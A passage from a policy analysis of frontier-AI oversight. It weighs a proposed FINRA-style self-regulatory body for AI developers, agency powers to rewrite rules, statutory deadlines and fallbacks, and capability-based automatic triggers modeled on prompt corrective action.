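A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would go further than private auditing, because it would write the rules as well as check compliance with them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces how quickly the idea spread after he proposed it in April. Google endorsed it in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a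 plan for one that would answer to the SEC.

Thomas's proposal is the most detailed. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join, except foreign companies, which would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three seats. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly instead of getting one seat each. A candidate for an independent seat would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. This rule should produce independent governors both sides respect, but it would also let the industry block anyone it considered too strict.

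A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $100 billion a year on AI computing, a 0.1% charge would raise $100 million. Thomas prefers this to a charge on developers because no single developer could then threaten the budget. He would spend much of the money on engineers, at about $1 million a year each.

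The SRO's inspectors would examine developers throughout a model's life, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before any use, even within the company. A developer could appeal a ruling to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. The agency could also act against developers itself, which gives the SRO a reason not to overlook violations.

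Thomas's strongest argument for a private body is that the president could not dismiss its board, even after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He also argues that Congress will not let civil servants earn $1 million, although it could in principle give an ordinary agency the same pay, funding and speed as a private body.

The protection would be incomplete. Under Thomas's design, the supervising agency must approve every rule and the budget, and can veto board members. The president could dismiss the agency's leaders, and a hostile administration could block new rules, though the SRO would keep its staff and could go on inspecting under existing ones. Courts also limit how much power a private body may have. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the brokers' SRO, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

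### Ordering a rule or rewriting it

An industry body can satisfy the law by writing one mild set of rules and then stopping. The supervising agency's powers determine how well it can respond. FERC can order NERC, the electricity SRO, to propose a standard on a subject but cannot write one itself, while the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the SROs it oversees.

| | Electricity | Stockbrokers | Thomas's plan for AI |
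|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | NERC | FINRA | New SRO |
| Supervising agency | FERC | SEC | A new agency built from the government's AI testing center |
| Funding | Charges on electricity users | Fees on brokers | Charge on computing providers |
| Agency can order a rule on a subject | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a deadline |
| Agency can write the rule itself | No | Yes | Yes, if the SRO's response is late or inadequate |

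NERC took two more rounds and two and a half years to close the loophole in the 2023 version of its winter standard for power plants. With the SEC's power, FERC could have closed the loophole itself after a single round of public comment. But that power would not have helped from 2011 to 2021, when FERC could already have ordered a winter standard and never did.

Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to rewrite an SRO's rules. The threat of a rewrite can still make an SRO act, provided the agency could carry it out. An agency with no AI specialists could not credibly threaten to write a better rule on protecting model weights. With an SRO, the government would therefore need fewer experts, but it would still need some.

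An administration could also use the power to rewrite rules to weaken a good one. Thomas would let the agency change rules only on listed subjects, after public comment and with reasons that a court could review.

### Objections, and where the plan stands

In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups also asked for compulsory audits and for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. They said the companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues more moderately that a self-regulatory organization can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

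The earlier cases give these critics some support. The American Petroleum Institute wrote drilling standards that almost any operator could meet, and NERC's committees persuaded the industry not to adopt a winter rule eight years before the Texas blackout. Neither body had the independent majority of rule-makers that Thomas wants. He also expects developers to want their rivals inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others.

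That is plausible for particular rules but less so for how strict the rules are overall. Electricity companies had a direct reason to want strict standards, because a neighbor's mistake could black out their own customers. An accident at one AI developer would mostly hurt outsiders. It might bring tougher laws for other developers, but all the members would save money if the rules stayed mild.

In July the plan seemed to be moving forward. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report, and Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a body operating before the end of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) said the industry and the administration could soon agree on the idea. But it was unclear what the body would test or what the SEC's role would be, according to Yang Chen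 of Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

By early December the administration had not announced a decision and had put its effort into the voluntary accord instead. None of the three main bills would create an SRO. Thomas suggests the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, shielded from antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the group's standards, once the testing center had approved them. Such a body could write guidelines but could not compel a developer that refused to join.

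### Deadlines and what happens if an agency misses them

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to issue rules on what a safety plan must contain, how to license IVOs, and which changes to a model or plan count as significant. All of these rules would need public comment. Regulators missed most of their early Dodd-Frank deadlines and finished the Volcker Rule more than two years late.

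The under secretary's new office would cover fewer subjects and would not have to agree with four other agencies, advantages that helped the CFTC finish its rules sooner. But the CFTC already had a staff, whereas the new office would have to hire people while writing its rules.

Whether the office meets its deadlines matters less than what happens if it doesn't. The duties to publish a safety plan and hire a yearly auditor would begin one year after the bill became law, even if the rules weren't ready. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client.

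Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rule came out on time in June, and the first IVO got its license that December. The largest developers would need an IVO by December 2028. If the rule were two years late, the deadline would slip to December 2030. An under secretary who opposed the program could postpone the requirement indefinitely by never granting a license. Someone could sue over a missed deadline for the rule or license, but a court would be more likely to order a rule than a license for a particular firm.

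Congress can write a harsher fallback for missed deadlines. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages, and barred companies from burying untreated waste if the agency missed the final deadline. The companies that produced the waste had good reason to want the agency to meet its deadlines, and it met most of them.

An equivalent for AI might bar the largest developers from releasing new models if the agency had not issued a licensing rule by a certain date. That would give developers a reason to help the agency finish the rule instead of slowing it down. But it would also punish companies for an official's delay, and an administration that wanted to hurt a developer could do so by holding up the rule. A milder fallback would have the government's own center assess the largest developers until the first IVO was ready, though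 the center would need funding for this.

### An automatic trigger for AI

Prompt corrective action forces regulators to act against weakly capitalized banks. An AI version would need a threshold that officials can measure, a response required by law, and safeguards against companies that try to avoid triggering that response without becoming safer.

Several existing rules have some of these features. Crossing the EU's computing threshold automatically triggers duties to test a model and reduce its risks. The threshold is easy to measure, but computing power is a poor guide to danger, and developers who train more efficiently can build a stronger model without crossing it. The July text reduces one form of evasion by counting the computing a developer uses to modify an older model.

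Developers' own safety plans come closer in substance, because some tie particular safeguards to what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as if the model had crossed the threshold, which removes the incentive to test too little. A company can rewrite its own plan, but California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its published plan, so a threshold in the plan has some legal force until the company changes it.

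The trigger in the July text is only partly automatic. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours, but the secretary could then decide to do nothing. The table compares thresholds Congress could use instead.

| Threshold | Suitable automatic response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Registration and testing before internal use | Says little about what the model can do |
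| Score on a dangerous-capability test | Stronger security and limits on who can use the model | Depends on how hard the testers tried |
| Serious incident, such as stolen weights | Report to the government and limits on use until the developer finds the cause | Comes after the damage, and developers may hide incidents |
| Auditor's finding still unrepaired after a set time | No new releases | Gives developers a reason to press auditors for mild findings |

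Rules triggered by test scores would need the most careful drafting. Suppose a rule applies when a model breaks into at least 5 of 10 test networks. A model that breaks into four when given two hours for each might break into seven when given 20, so the rule would have to fix the time, tools and effort allowed. A regulator or IVO would have to run the tests with questions the developer had not seen. Models would also soon pass any fixed score, which is tolerable if passing triggers a permanent safeguard, such as better protection of the weights, but not if it triggers a ban.

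The other difficulty is deciding what response a trigger should require. A bank whose equity has fallen below 2% of its assets is close to failure, so closing it destroys little value. A model that crosses a capability threshold may be safe and very valuable, so an automatic ban would often be a mistake. Congress could reserve automatic responses for inexpensive measures, such as notifying the government and tightening security, and leave suspensions to officials who must give reasons.

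AI test scores do have one advantage over bank capital ratios, which fall only after a bank has made bad loans. A capability test can show what a model could do before anyone has used it that way.

Congress would also have to decide whom the trigger binds. Prompt corrective action binds the regulator, and the OTS got around it by letting IndyMac count money that had arrived late. If the law instead required the developer to strengthen its security as soon as a test result crossed the threshold, the duty would apply even if no official wanted to enforce it at the time. A later administration, a state given the power to sue, or an injured customer could still hold the developer to it.
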